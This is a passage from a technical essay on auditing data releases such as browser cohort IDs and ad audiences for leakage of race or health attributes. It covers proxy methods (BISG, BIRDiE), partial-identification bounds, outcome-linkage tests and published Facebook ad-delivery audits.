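A positive result proves a leak if the excess is too large to be chance and the proxy's error is non-differential, meaning that the proxy is related to the cohort only through race. The auditor does not need to know the error rates. If race and cohort were independent, such a proxy would assign a given race to the same share of every cohort, so unequal shares mean that race and cohort are not independent.

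Few proxies meet this condition exactly, but a limit on how much the errors vary can be enough to detect a leak. Suppose both error rates in every cohort are within 3 points of the overall rates. Uneven errors can then change the proxy excess by at most 3 points, so a larger excess proves a leak. With overall rates of 0.80 and 0.05, a proxy excess of 9 points would mean a true excess of between 8 and 16 points. Reporting such a range instead of a single estimate is called partial identification. A proxy excess of zero would still allow a true excess of up to 4 points in either direction.

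The limit is hard to establish because the auditor can't measure the error rates in a cohort without knowing the race of some of its members. An auditor who knew that for enough people in every cohort could count members by race directly. Error rates from another population show how accurate the proxy is on average, but not whether its mistakes are concentrated in particular cohorts. A null result therefore rarely clears a system, because the proxy data look the same whether there is no leak or the errors hide one.

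A null result also applies only to the categories in the proxy. BISG puts people of Chinese, Indian and Filipino descent in a single group, so cohorts could separate them almost perfectly while the Asian share stayed the same in every cohort.

### What happened in North Carolina

Xin and colleagues measured how a proxy's errors distort a real comparison. North Carolina's public voter file contains each voter's name and the race they gave at registration. The researchers ran BIFSG on 1.85 million voters in the 100 ZIP codes with the most voters and assigned each person to the most probable of five groups.

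The labels matched the voters' own answers 81% of the time, but they were right for only 65% of Black voters and wrongly labeled 7% of other voters as Black. If these rates were the same in every cohort, a − b would be 0.65 − 0.07 = 0.58, and a 12-point excess of Black members would be measured as 6.9 points. A cohort would fail Google's test only if its true excess were more than 17 points.

The researchers then assigned each voter the average monthly car-insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. They compared each group's premiums with those of white voters, first using self-reported race and then using the proxy. A leak test makes the same comparison for cohort membership instead of premiums.

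| Group | Extra premium, self-reported race | Predicted from mixing alone | Extra premium, proxy race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Other | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

The middle column shows what would happen if the labels only mixed the groups together. Xin and colleagues derive it from the confusion matrix, a table of how many people in each true group received each label. Of the voters whom BIFSG labelled Black, 74% were Black and 22% were white, so their average premium partly reflects what white voters pay. Of those it labelled white, 11% were Black. This mixing alone would narrow the gap between the two averages from $2.66 to $1.71.

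The paper proves that mixing must reduce the overall spread between groups if, for every pair of groups, as many people move one way as the other. The gaps also shrank in the real data, which do not fit this condition closely. BIFSG labelled 140,072 Black voters white but only 82,036 white voters Black.

But with the proxy labels and the actual premiums, the gap for Black voters was $3.42, which is 29% larger than the true gap and twice what mixing predicts. This happened because the errors followed geography. For every 100 additional Black voters in a ZIP code, BIFSG counted about 122. It tended to give people the race of their neighbours, so the labelled groups lived further apart than the real ones, and premiums depend on where people live. After controlling for age, sex and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the proxy gap was still larger than the true one, at $2.27 compared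 with $1.74.

This is close to the worst case for exaggeration, because two voters of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code were always assigned the same premium, whatever their race. A cohort system can also separate neighbours of different races, which changes the direction of the error.

### Labels or probabilities

An auditor can use the probabilities directly instead of labelling people. Someone with a 43% chance of being Black adds 0.43 to the count of Black members, and the estimated Black share of a cohort is the average probability among its members. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) call this the weighted estimator and compare it with the thresholded estimator, which labels everyone whose probability exceeds a cut-off and drops the rest.

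They illustrate the difference with two neighbourhoods of 100 people. Group a makes up 70% of the rich neighbourhood and 30% of the poor one, and a lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. The true gap in approval rates is 40 points. With a cut-off of 50%, the thresholded estimator assigns everyone in the rich neighbourhood to group a and everyone in the poor one to group b, so its estimated gap is 100 points.

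An auditor can use the same neighbourhoods to compare two cohort systems. One makes each neighbourhood a cohort. The other puts everyone in group a in one cohort and everyone in group b in the other, which is the largest leak possible.

| How the system forms its two cohorts | True share of group a | Thresholded estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| By neighbourhood | 70% and 30% | 100% and 0% | 70% and 30% |
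| By group | 100% and 0% | 70% and 30% | 58% and 42% |

The thresholded estimate is too high in the first case and too low in the second. The weighted estimate is exactly right in the first case. It is far too low in the second because it gives neighbours the same probability even when the system has put them in different cohorts.

Chen and colleagues prove a general formula for the weighted estimator. Let Z be the information in the proxy, such as name and address. For the share of a group that falls into cohort r,

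estimated share − true share = −E[Cov(1{S = 1}, 1{R = r} | Z)] ÷ Pr(S = 1).

The covariance measures whether people in the group are more likely to be in the cohort than others with the same name and address. If they are more likely, the estimate is too low. If both are equally likely, the estimate is correct in a large sample.

The weighted estimator assumes that the cohort number reveals nothing about race beyond what the name and address already reveal, which means that there is no conditional leakage when W is the name and address. This is a serious limitation for a leak test. The estimator can find cohorts that reflect where people live, but an online shop could already guess its customers' race from their addresses. The estimator cannot detect what the cohort number adds to that guess.

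An exception is when Z includes the whole browsing history used by the cohort algorithm. Cohorts depend only on that history, so people with the same Z are always in the same cohort and the covariance is zero. An auditor with the raw inputs could train a model on a labelled panel to predict race from browsing, then average its probabilities in each cohort. The averages would be right as long as the probabilities were accurate for the people in the release, even if they were rarely close to 0 or 1.

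Chen and colleagues tested both estimators on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which lenders had recorded race. They used the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract as the proxy. The thresholded estimator overstated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. The weighted estimator understated them, because most people lived in tracts where white applicants were approved more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. Raising the thresholded estimator's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63% and generally increased the overstatement. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, the thresholded estimator could overstate or understate the gap.

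### Using surnames to correct the estimate

McCartan and colleagues propose a correction called BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation), which allows outcomes to differ between neighbours of different races. It assumes instead that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same area.

Suppose that BISG gives people with one surname in a district a 90% chance of being Black, and people with another surname a 20% chance. In the first set, 4.6% are in a certain cohort, and in the second, 1.8%. If x is the rate for Black residents and y the rate for everyone else, then

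0.9x + 0.1y = 4.6% and 0.2x + 0.8y = 1.8%.

The only solution is x = 5% and y = 1%, so Black residents are five times as likely as others to be in the cohort. If the two surnames are equally common, the weighted estimator gives 4.1% and 2.1%, a ratio of only about two. A real district has many more surnames than races, so there are more equations than unknowns. BIRDiE fits them all with a statistical model that keeps every rate between 0 and 100% and can share information between areas.

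The researchers tested this on a million North Carolina voters, using party registration as the outcome. Black voters were 54.6 percentage points more likely than white voters to register as Democrats. The weighted estimator estimated the gap at 24.1 points and the thresholded one at 32.5, even though the most probable race was correct for nearly 80% of voters. BIRDiE used the same probabilities and estimated the gap at 48.5 points.

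Labelling people by their most probable race thus understated a gap in this study and overstated one in Xin and colleagues' study, even though both studies covered the same state and their labels were similarly accurate. Party registration differs sharply between Black and white neighbours, whereas the insurance premiums could not differ between them. An auditor who does not know which of these two outcomes a cohort system resembles cannot tell whether the labels will understate or overstate a gap.

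BIRDiE's own assumption fails if surnames are related to the outcome for reasons other than race. McCartan and colleagues checked for this by sorting surnames into nine groups by likely origin. The groups had small correlations with party registration, around 0.01, and adding them to the model changed the estimated registration rates by only 1 point on average. The assumption may hold less well for browsing, because people called Gupta and people called Nguyen probably read different news sites, some in different languages, and BISG counts both as Asian. It is more plausible for Black and white Americans, but an auditor should repeat the check with cohorts as the outcome.

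The number of cohorts is another obstacle. BIRDiE estimates a rate for each combination of outcome, race and area. With FLoC's 33,872 cohorts as the outcomes, most combinations would contain nobody. An auditor could test one cohort at a time against all the others, or merge cohorts whose codes begin with the same eight bits. Merging would leave at most 256 groups but could hide leaks that appear only in the finer divisions.

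### The case for proxies

Defenders of proxies argue that the alternative is usually no test at all. The CFPB says regulators need information on race to enforce fair-lending law, and that they use proxies where lenders may not collect it. In 2013, regulators used BISG to support a $98 million action against Ally, a car lender. Critics in Congress called the method "junk science", partly because it seemed to overstate disparities. Chen and colleagues explain how proxies can do this, but say they did not aim to criticise proxies in general.

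The evidence that BISG estimates race well is fairly good. The CFPB cites research finding that BISG probabilities correlate highly with self-reported race and are more accurate than guesses from surname or address alone. McCartan and colleagues add that the probabilities are generally well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of people given a 70% probability of being Black are Black. They argue that calibration matters more than the number of correct guesses when the goal is to compare groups. Using BIRDiE, they estimated from 17 million US tax returns, which do not record race, that 10.6% of white filers and 6.5% of Black filers claim the mortgage interest deduction.

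Xin and colleagues are more sceptical, but would still use proxies as a diagnostic tool, not as a definitive measure of discrimination. That seems the right role for proxies in a leak test too. An online shop could have used BISG to check FLoC for racial clustering without asking its customers anything. If a cohort had appeared to be 60% Black in a country that is 13% Black, that would have justified asking a sample of its members for their race. Their answers would also have shown how often BISG was wrong in that cohort.

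## Bounding the leak when the labels are in another dataset

The weighted estimator gives a single number because it assumes that, among people with the same name and address, race is unrelated to cohort. An auditor who doubts this can drop the assumption and use partial identification instead.

Suppose an online shop has a table of its customers' cohort numbers and postcodes, and the census office publishes the racial make-up of each postcode. No table has both cohort and race, and the two tables share no identifier for individual people, so the auditor cannot join them row by row. Economists call this kind of problem data combination. *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport* (2026) gives another example, measuring the effect of a medical treatment, where nobody observes the same person both with and without the treatment.

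### Two districts

Suppose a district has 100 residents, of whom 20 are in cohort 43A7 and 60 belong to a certain racial group. Each resident is either in the cohort or not, and either in the group or not, which makes four categories. The auditor knows the totals but not the number of residents in each category. Any one of those numbers would determine the other three, but the totals alone don't determine any of them. More data of the same kind would not help, because the totals are already exact.

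The totals do limit the overlap. If a share p of residents belong to the group and a share q are in the cohort, then

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ share in both ≤ min(p, q).

The overlap can't be larger than the smaller of the two shares. If the shares add up to more than 100%, some people must be in both. Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds.

In this district, between 0 and 20 people are in both the cohort and the group, so the group's share of the cohort could be anything from 0 to 100%. If 95 of the 100 residents belonged to the group, at least 15 of the 20 cohort members would belong to it, so its share of the cohort would be between 75% and 100%.

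To combine districts, the auditor adds up the smallest possible overlaps and then the largest. Here are two such districts with 1,000 residents each.

| | District 1 | District 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the group | 600 | 950 | 1,550 |
| In the cohort | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| In both, at least | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| In both, at most | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Group's share of the cohort | 0–100% | 75–100% | 37.5–100% |

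The group makes up 77.5% of the population, so the cohort could under-represent it by 40 percentage points or over-represent it by 22.5. An auditor who used only the two districts' combined totals would get a range of 0 to 100% for the group's share of the cohort. *Generalizing Couple-Randomized Trials Under Limited Overlap and Missing Partner Linkage* (2026) uses the same method to bound how many couples both have diabetes, when a survey gives the rates for wives and husbands in each racial group but not who is married to whom.

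The bounds can sometimes prove a leak. If 20 of the cohort's 400 members lived in district 1 and 380 in district 2, at least 330 would have to belong to the group. That is 82.5% of the cohort, more than the group's 77.5% share of the population. The auditor would not need to assume anything about how race and cohort are related within a district.

But this leak comes entirely from where the members live. Within any single district, the bounds always allow the group's share of the cohort to equal its share of the district, so the bounds can never show that a cohort number reveals more about race than the postcode does.

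The bounds are also weak for small cohorts. In a district where a share q of residents are in the cohort, they rule something out only if the group's share of the district is below q or above 1 − q. That means below 20% or above 80% for a cohort with 20% of the residents, and below 1% or above 99% for one with 1%. FLoC's average cohort had about 0.003% of users, so the bounds would be nearly useless there unless a cohort's members were concentrated in a few postcodes. They work better for releases with few possible values, or for cohorts the auditor has merged.

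### What narrows the range

In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) apply these limits to differences between groups, such as the gap in loan approval rates. Their bounds are sharp, meaning that every value in the range is consistent with both tables and no value outside it is. In the two districts above, the cohort could range from 150 of the 1,550 people in the group and 250 of the 450 others to 400 people in the group and none of the others. The percentage of the group in the cohort minus the percentage of the others in it is therefore between −46 and +26 points.

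The paper proves that the gap has a single possible value if the shared variable perfectly predicts either the group or the release. Otherwise, the gap generally has a range of possible values. In each district, the width of the range for the overlap is the smallest of p, 1 − p, q and 1 − q, so the auditor should look for a shared variable that makes at least one of these small. For example, city blocks are usually more racially uniform than postcodes.

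Kallus and colleagues tested the bounds on two datasets that included race, so they could compare the ranges with the true gaps. The first was US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 by people earning up to $100,000. They took the lending decisions from a sample of 14,903 applications and the race figures from the full set, about a thousand times as large. The shared variable was county, income or both. All the ranges contained the true gap, but they were wide and none excluded zero. Sampling error was small, so a larger sample would hardly have narrowed them. Adding income to county made little difference.

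The second dataset covered 4,891 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies a lot between people. The researchers built a program to recommend a high or low dose, and asked whether it was equally likely to recommend a high dose to patients of different races who needed one. They took the recommendations from half of the patients and race from the other half. The two halves shared data on two genes that affect the dose and are strongly related to race. These genes were enough to show that, among patients who needed a high dose, the program recommended one less often to Asian patients than to others. Adding the patients' other medicines to the shared data showed that it recommended one more often to Black patients than to others, but not whether the rate was higher for Black or white patients.

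In leak-test terms, the recommendation is the release and the need for a high dose is the permitted information, so the warfarin result is evidence of conditional leakage. It required far fewer people than the mortgage study because the shared variable was much more informative.

An auditor without such a variable can add assumptions. Kallus and colleagues assumed that the relationship between race and approval changes only gradually with income. Under the strongest version of this assumption that the data allowed, the range for income alone ran from roughly equal approval rates to a higher rate for white applicants than for Black ones. The auditor cannot confirm such an assumption from the two tables, so has to defend it on other grounds.

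A limit on the odds ratio may be easier to explain. The odds ratio is the odds that a member of the group is in the cohort, divided by the odds for anyone else in the same district. *Generalizing Couple-Randomized Trials Under Limited Overlap and Missing Partner Linkage* gives a formula for the exact overlap when the odds ratio is known. If the auditor assumes the ratio is between ½ and 2, the group's share of the cohort is between 46% and 73% in district 1, instead of between 0 and 100%, and between 69% and 85% for the two districts together.

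Even the bounds with no added assumptions require the racial figures to be accurate for the people in the release. A shop's customers may not be typical of their postcodes. If 60% of a postcode's residents are Black but only 30% of the shop's customers there are, the auditor will use the wrong p, and the true value may fall outside the bounds.

### Race and tax audits in the United States

The largest application so far is to audits by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which does not record taxpayers' race. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS audited some 780,000. It used BIFSG to estimate each taxpayer's probability of being Black from their names and neighbourhood.

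The bounds of Kallus and colleagues could not show whether the IRS audited Black taxpayers more or less often than others, mainly because audits are rare, like membership of a small cohort. About 12% of taxpayers are Black, and the IRS audited 0.53% of returns. Without names or addresses, we can only say that the audit rate for Black taxpayers was between 0.6 percentage points lower than for others, if no audited taxpayer was Black, and 4.3 points higher, if all of them were.

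Elzayn and colleagues therefore added an assumption about the direction of the errors. They used two estimates of the gap. One was the weighted estimate from the previous section. The other was the slope of a straight line fitted to audits and race probabilities, which is the rise in the audit rate as the probability of being Black goes from 0 to 1. Let R be 1 for an audited taxpayer, S be 1 for a Black taxpayer, and b be the estimated probability. If the probabilities are accurate on average, then in a large sample

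weighted estimate = true gap − E[Cov(R, S | b)] ÷ Var(S)

slope estimate = true gap + E[Cov(R, b | S)] ÷ Var(b).

The first covariance is positive if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same estimated probability of being Black. The second is positive if, among taxpayers of the same race, the IRS more often audits those whose names and neighbourhoods suggest that they are Black. If both are positive, the weighted estimate is too low, the slope estimate is too high, and the true value is between them.

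To check this, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records that included race. Both covariances were positive and statistically significant, and remained so after the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the whole country.

The resulting range for the national gap was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points, so the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The IRS did not use race to select returns, but someone who learned that a taxpayer had been audited should still have raised the probability that the person was Black from 12% to between about 29% and 40%.

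The assumption did not hold for everyone. Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the earned income tax credit, a benefit for workers on low and middle incomes, and the North Carolina data supported both conditions for them. The researchers could not establish the sign of the second covariance for people who did not claim the credit. The true gap among non-claimants in North Carolina was slightly larger than the slope estimate, so the range would not have included it. An auditor who uses this method should check both conditions for each group of interest, which requires labels for at least some people.

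### Listing every possibility

*Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) finds the range by brute force. In its example, a bank knows applicants' savings and occupations, and a public dataset gives occupation and ethnicity. With two categories for each variable, there are eight possible combinations. The two datasets constrain the share of people in each, but leave two of the eight shares free to vary. The researchers try 100 values for each of those two, discard impossible results and calculate the gap in approval rates for the rest.

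In 25,000 simulated cases, the range always contained the true gap, but its average width was 57 percentage points, so it would often have included zero. The average of the possible gaps had a mean error of only −0.2 points. However, errors in opposite directions cancel out in that mean, and the standard deviation was 15 points, so the average could be badly wrong in any one case.

A wide range can still be enough to answer a specific question. In a test on census income data, the researchers compared how often a model gave men and women a favourable prediction. Every possible ratio of the two rates was below 0.8, the level below which US employment regulators begin to suspect discrimination.

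Brute-force search quickly becomes impractical. With five yes-or-no variables instead of three, it could require checking 10³⁶ combinations. An auditor who needs only the ends of the range can calculate them directly with the formula from Kallus and colleagues.

### Bounds from a proxy's overall error rate

Sometimes the owner of the other dataset will share a proxy trained on it and the proxy's error rate, but not the labels. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues, 2025) uses the proxy and its error rate to bound how wrong a model's predictions could be for a group that the auditor cannot see. Multiaccuracy requires predictions to be right on average in every group. Multicalibration requires this at each level of prediction, so that, for example, about 30% of the women given a 30% risk turn out to have the disease.

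If the proxy misclassifies a share e of people, then

true error for the group ≤ error for the proxy group + min(e, √(e × m)),

where m is the model's mean squared error. (The errors are averages over the whole population, so small groups count for less.) Each misclassified person can change the total by no more than the model's error for that person. A good proxy or a good model therefore makes the bound tighter.

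The researchers applied the bound to 127,118 chest X-rays, using proxies for race and sex they trained on the images. For one model, the worst possible multicalibration error was 0.42, on a scale from 0 to 1. After they recalibrated the model for the proxy groups, the worst possible error fell to 0.13. In two tests on Californian census data, it fell from 0.21 to 0.13 and from 0.25 to 0.09.

These figures measure prediction errors, but an auditor can use similar reasoning to bound a cohort's leak. In the worst case, everyone the proxy misclassifies is in the same cohort. If the proxy misclassifies a share e of the population and that cohort holds a share c, the proxy's estimate of the attribute's share in the cohort can be off by at most e/c. Bharti and colleagues' proxy for women was wrong about 2.7% of patients, so in a cohort with 20% of all patients, it could be off by at most 13.5 percentage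 points. If it labelled 70% of that cohort as women, the true share would be at least 56.5%, which would prove a leak if half of all patients were women. In a cohort with less than 2.7% of patients, the proxy could be wrong about everyone.

This bound is looser than the one in the previous section, which limited the proxy's error rates in each cohort. But the auditor can find the overall error rate from a labelled sample of similar people, without knowing anyone's cohort.

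### Reporting a range that includes zero

If the range for a cohort's excess includes zero, the data are consistent with no leak, but they may also be consistent with a large one, so the auditor should always report both ends. Suppose the largest acceptable excess is 10 points in either direction. If the range is −2 to +3 points, the auditor can clear the cohort for that attribute, even though the range does not show that the leak is exactly zero. The range in the two-district example, −40 to +22.5, is too wide to clear the cohort. The auditor should call that result unresolved, because reporting "no evidence of a leak" would be true but misleading.

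The auditor should also show how the range depends on the assumptions. For the two districts, the results would be as follows.

| Assumption about each district | Group's share of the cohort |
|---|---|
| None | 37.5–100% |
| Odds ratio between ½ and 2 | 69–85% |
| Race and cohort are independent | 77.5% |

The last row matches the population share exactly, but only because the auditor assumed no leak within either district. The middle of a range is no better as a single estimate, because nothing in the data makes it more likely than the ends.

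Sampling error widens the range, and the auditor should report this error separately. Kallus and colleagues do this by extending each end of the range by its own margin of error. If the margins are small, as they were in the mortgage study, collecting more records of the same kind would barely narrow the range. A few labels would be much more useful. With the race of 100 randomly chosen cohort members, the auditor could estimate the group's share to within about 8 percentage points without using the postcodes.

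## Linking the release to recorded outcomes

An auditor who cannot collect labels may still find records of outcomes that are related to the sensitive attribute. For example, people with diabetes buy more from pharmacies, and patients with some illnesses return to hospital more often. An outcome-linkage test joins the release to an outcome that somebody else has recorded, then uses differences in the outcome to infer differences in the sensitive attribute.

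### How the test works

The auditor chooses an outcome Y whose rate differs between people with and without S, according to a survey or published study. Suppose 30% of people with diabetes bought something from a certain online pharmacy last year, compared with 10% of everyone else. The auditor then joins the pharmacy's customer records to a file of cohort numbers, using an identifier that appears in both, such as an email address, to find what share of each cohort bought something.

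To get from purchases to diabetes, the auditor has to assume that the outcome depends on the cohort only through S. Diabetics must be equally likely to use the pharmacy whichever cohort they are in, and so must everyone else. The outcome is then in effect a very inaccurate proxy with non-differential error, so the formula for such a proxy applies. If y₁ is the outcome rate for people with the attribute, y₀ the rate for people without it, q the attribute's share of the cohort and p its share of the population, then

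excess outcome rate = (y₁ − y₀) × (q − p).

In the example, y₁ − y₀ is 0.20. If 13% of the population has diabetes, 12.6% of it should have bought something. If 15.6% of cohort 43A7 did, the 3-point excess, divided by 0.20, implies that the cohort's share of diabetics is 15 points above the population's, or 28%.

As with other proxies of this kind, an excess too large to be due to chance proves a leak even if the auditor doesn't know the two rates.

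The test needs a lot of people, because most diabetics did not use the pharmacy and most of its customers are not diabetic. In a cohort of 2,000, the standard error of the outcome rate is about 0.74 points. Dividing by 0.20 gives a standard error of 3.7 points for the estimated share of diabetics. A direct count of diabetics would have a standard error of 0.75 points, so the auditor needs about 24 times as many people for the same precision. Even if a cohort's outcome rate matches the population's, its share of diabetics could still be 7 points higher or lower than the population's.

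Sometimes the data show that the assumption is wrong. If 35% of a large cohort had used the pharmacy, diabetes could not be the only reason, since a cohort of only diabetics would reach just 30%. A second outcome provides another check. Suppose that 50% of diabetics and 20% of other people had an eye test last year. A cohort with 15 points more diabetics should then have 4.5 points more eye tests. If it has no more eye tests than usual, at least one of the two outcomes depends on something else about the cohort.

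### How the inference fails

Cohorts reflect many things about people, and some of these affect the outcome directly. Suppose people with high incomes are 10 points more likely to use the online pharmacy, whether or not they have diabetes, and make up 20% of the population but 50% of one cohort. That alone raises the cohort's pharmacy use by 3 points, so the auditor would report 15 points more diabetics even if the cohort had the usual share. Income could also hide a leak if a cohort had more diabetics but fewer high earners.

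An auditor who knows people's incomes can compare cohorts within each income band. This measures conditional leakage, which is what a cohort reveals about the sensitive attribute beyond the permitted information, in this case income. If a cohort has more diabetics only because its members are poorer, the comparison will find no leak, but someone who doesn't know the members' incomes can still infer something about diabetes from the cohort number.

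The release can also change the outcome. If the pharmacy reads cohort numbers and offers cohort 43A7 a discount, people in that cohort will buy more because of it. To avoid this, the auditor can use outcomes from before anyone received the release, or from an organisation that never received it.

With FLoC, the outcome could also have affected the release, because customers of an online pharmacy visit its website, and those visits helped determine their cohort. Some cohorts would therefore have had more pharmacy customers even if purchases had nothing to do with diabetes. Prescriptions collected in person would have been a better outcome to use.

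An embedding has no ready-made groups to compare, so the auditor can train a model on half of the patients to predict the outcome from the embedding, then sort the other half into ten groups by predicted risk and compare how often each group had the outcome. But the central assumption is much less plausible for an embedding. A chest X-ray shows many signs of illness that make a patient more likely to return to hospital, so an embedding that predicts readmission may reveal nothing about chest tubes. Comparing patients with the same diagnosis removes only part of the problem, because some collapsed lungs are more serious than others.

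### Comparison outcomes

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they compare patients who took different drugs, since the patients may also differ in other ways. They can check for this by looking at an outcome that the drugs should not affect. If it differs between the groups, something other than the drugs is probably responsible. Epidemiologists call such an outcome a negative control. *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (Shi, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020) describes how to use one to detect bias and sometimes correct for it.

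In a leak test, a comparison outcome should be equally common among people with and without S but should respond to the same outside influences as Y. Suppose diabetics and other people are equally likely to buy sunscreen from the pharmacy, and people with high incomes buy more of it. If a cohort's sunscreen purchases are also 3 points above normal, income probably explains both excesses. If they are normal, income is a less likely explanation.

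An auditor can use many comparison outcomes to see how large an excess can arise without a leak. *Evaluating the impact of instrumental variables in propensity score models* (2024) compares two blood thinners, dabigatran and warfarin, on 49 outcomes that neither drug should affect more than the other. The spread of the 49 results indicates how much bias remains after the usual adjustments. The auditor could do the same with 49 products that are about as popular as the real outcome. If the cohort's excesses for these products had a standard deviation of 1.5 points around zero, an excess of 3 points for the real outcome would be only two standard deviations from zero, however many customers the pharmacy had.

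A comparison outcome can reveal only the influences that affect it. For example, using sunscreen as the comparison outcome would not reveal that a cohort's members have a health plan that pays for medicines bought online.

### The economists' outcome test

In economics, an "outcome test" checks for bias in decisions about people whose group is known. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) traces it to Gary Becker, who proposed comparing how often decisions succeed for each group instead of how often each group receives a favourable one. If minority borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the lender may have held them to a higher standard. An outcome-linkage test is instead used when people's group is unknown, to check whether the release depends on it.

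Becker's test can mislead even when the lender treats everyone alike. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying. In one group, half of the approved borrowers have an 82% chance and half have a 98% chance, so 90% repay. In the other group, every approved borrower has an 85% chance, so 85% repay. The repayment rates differ even though the lender applied the same standard to both groups. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) found that it produced misleading results in data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina. Outcome-linkage tests have a similar weakness, because an auditor using either kind of test can mistake other differences between people for the one being tested.

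### Using voter files to audit Facebook

Some of the most developed linkage audits are of online advertising. The researchers worked in the opposite direction from the pharmacy example, starting with people whose race was on public record. They had the platform link these people to its accounts and used the ads they saw as the outcome. The release is the audience the platform chooses for an ad, and an advertiser can learn that someone is in it when they click.

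Facebook lets advertisers upload a list of names and addresses, matches it to user accounts, and shows their ad to some of those users. It then reports how many people saw the ad by age, gender and region, but not by race. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) got around this by using region as a proxy for race. They used North Carolina's voter file to build lists of only white voters from some regions, such as Raleigh–Durham, and only Black voters from others, such as Charlotte. They then counted each viewer Facebook reported in Raleigh–Durham as white.

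This would give the wrong answer if people in Charlotte liked an ad more than people in Raleigh–Durham did. So the researchers also built a flipped list, with Black voters from Raleigh–Durham and white voters from Charlotte. A racial skew would appear in both results, while a regional preference would push them in opposite directions.

The researchers ran ads at the same time, with the same budget, and targeted them at the same list of people. An ad for the year's best country albums reached an audience that was 80% white, compared with 13% for hip-hop albums and 45% for albums in general. Among people on this list, the odds that a viewer was white were about 27 times as high for the country ad as for the hip-hop ad. Job ads also reached different audiences, which were over 70% white for lumber industry jobs and over 75% Black for janitor jobs.

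The music and job ads ran on only one version of the list, so regional tastes may explain part of those differences. The housing ads ran on both versions, and the Black share of their audiences ranged from 51% to 72%. The researchers had to discard the views from outside the chosen regions, about 10% of the total.

To test whether users' reactions caused the skew, the researchers made the images 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but a computer could still read the picture. Ads with hidden images of stereotypically male interests still reached more men than ads with stereotypically female ones. Facebook's software was evidently analysing the images itself to choose audiences.

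These figures are historical. Meta has since introduced a system to even out the delivery of housing, job and credit ads.

### Removing the attribute from the inputs

Facebook also had a tool, Lookalike Audiences, that closely resembled a cohort system. It took a list of people and found other users similar to them. After a lawsuit over housing discrimination, Facebook agreed in 2019 to create a version called Special Ad Audiences for housing, job and credit ads. This version ignored age, gender, postcode and several other profile fields.

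Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, gave both tools the same lists and compared the results. When the list contained only women, women made up 96.1% of the people an ad reached in the Lookalike audience and 91.2% of those the same ad reached in the Special Ad audience. Removing gender from the inputs made little difference, presumably because the remaining data on users' behaviour was enough to infer gender.

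The researchers could test for race without running any ads. They uploaded a list of 10,000 Black voters from North Carolina and had Facebook build an audience from it. To find out how many other Black voters that audience contained, they uploaded a second list of 900,000 Black voters and asked Facebook to estimate how many people in the audience an ad could reach with and without excluding the second list. The drop in the estimate showed how many people on that list were in the audience. They then repeated the steps with white voters.

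| List used to build the audience | Tool | Black voters included | White voters included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| 10,000 Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| 10,000 white voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 white voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

In the second row, Black voters were about five times as likely as white voters to be in the audience, so by Bayes' rule, learning that one of these voters was in it should multiply the odds that the voter is Black by about five. The Special Ad audiences in the table are no less skewed than the Lookalike ones, but they were slightly less skewed on average when the researchers repeated the test with 20 different lists of each race.

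Most members of these audiences were not on the North Carolina lists, so their race was unknown. Sapiezynski and colleagues therefore call the result suggestive, not conclusive, for the audiences as a whole. For the voters who were on the lists, it is good evidence of a leak. In a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads.

### Paired ads

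An ad's audience can be skewed for reasons unrelated to its content. When Ali and colleagues ran identical ads with different budgets, men made up over 55% of the audience at the lowest budgets and under 45% at the highest, probably because other advertisers were bidding more for women. So a 60% Black audience for a single ad is weak evidence about how the platform treats that ad.

Auditors account for competition from other advertisers and differences in who is online by running two ads at the same time, with the same budget and list. These factors should affect both ads equally, so a difference between their audiences must come from how the platform treats them. The second ad serves much the same purpose as a comparison outcome.

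Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, paired for-profit colleges, where 25% of students are Black, with public ones, where 14% are. They chose colleges that offered online degrees and were mostly easy to get into, and used similar neutral images and wording. Each list had 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters. If s₁ and s₂ are the Black shares of the two audiences and n₁ and n₂ are their sizes, the test statistic is

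Z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √(s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where s is the Black share of both audiences combined. A value above 1.64 is statistically significant.

The for-profit college's ad reached a larger share of Black users in all six tests, and the difference was significant in five. In one test the difference was 7 points, which would be nearly four standard errors with 1,500 viewers per ad, about the smallest number in these tests. The gaps were larger when the researchers used the colleges' own images, which often showed students' faces.

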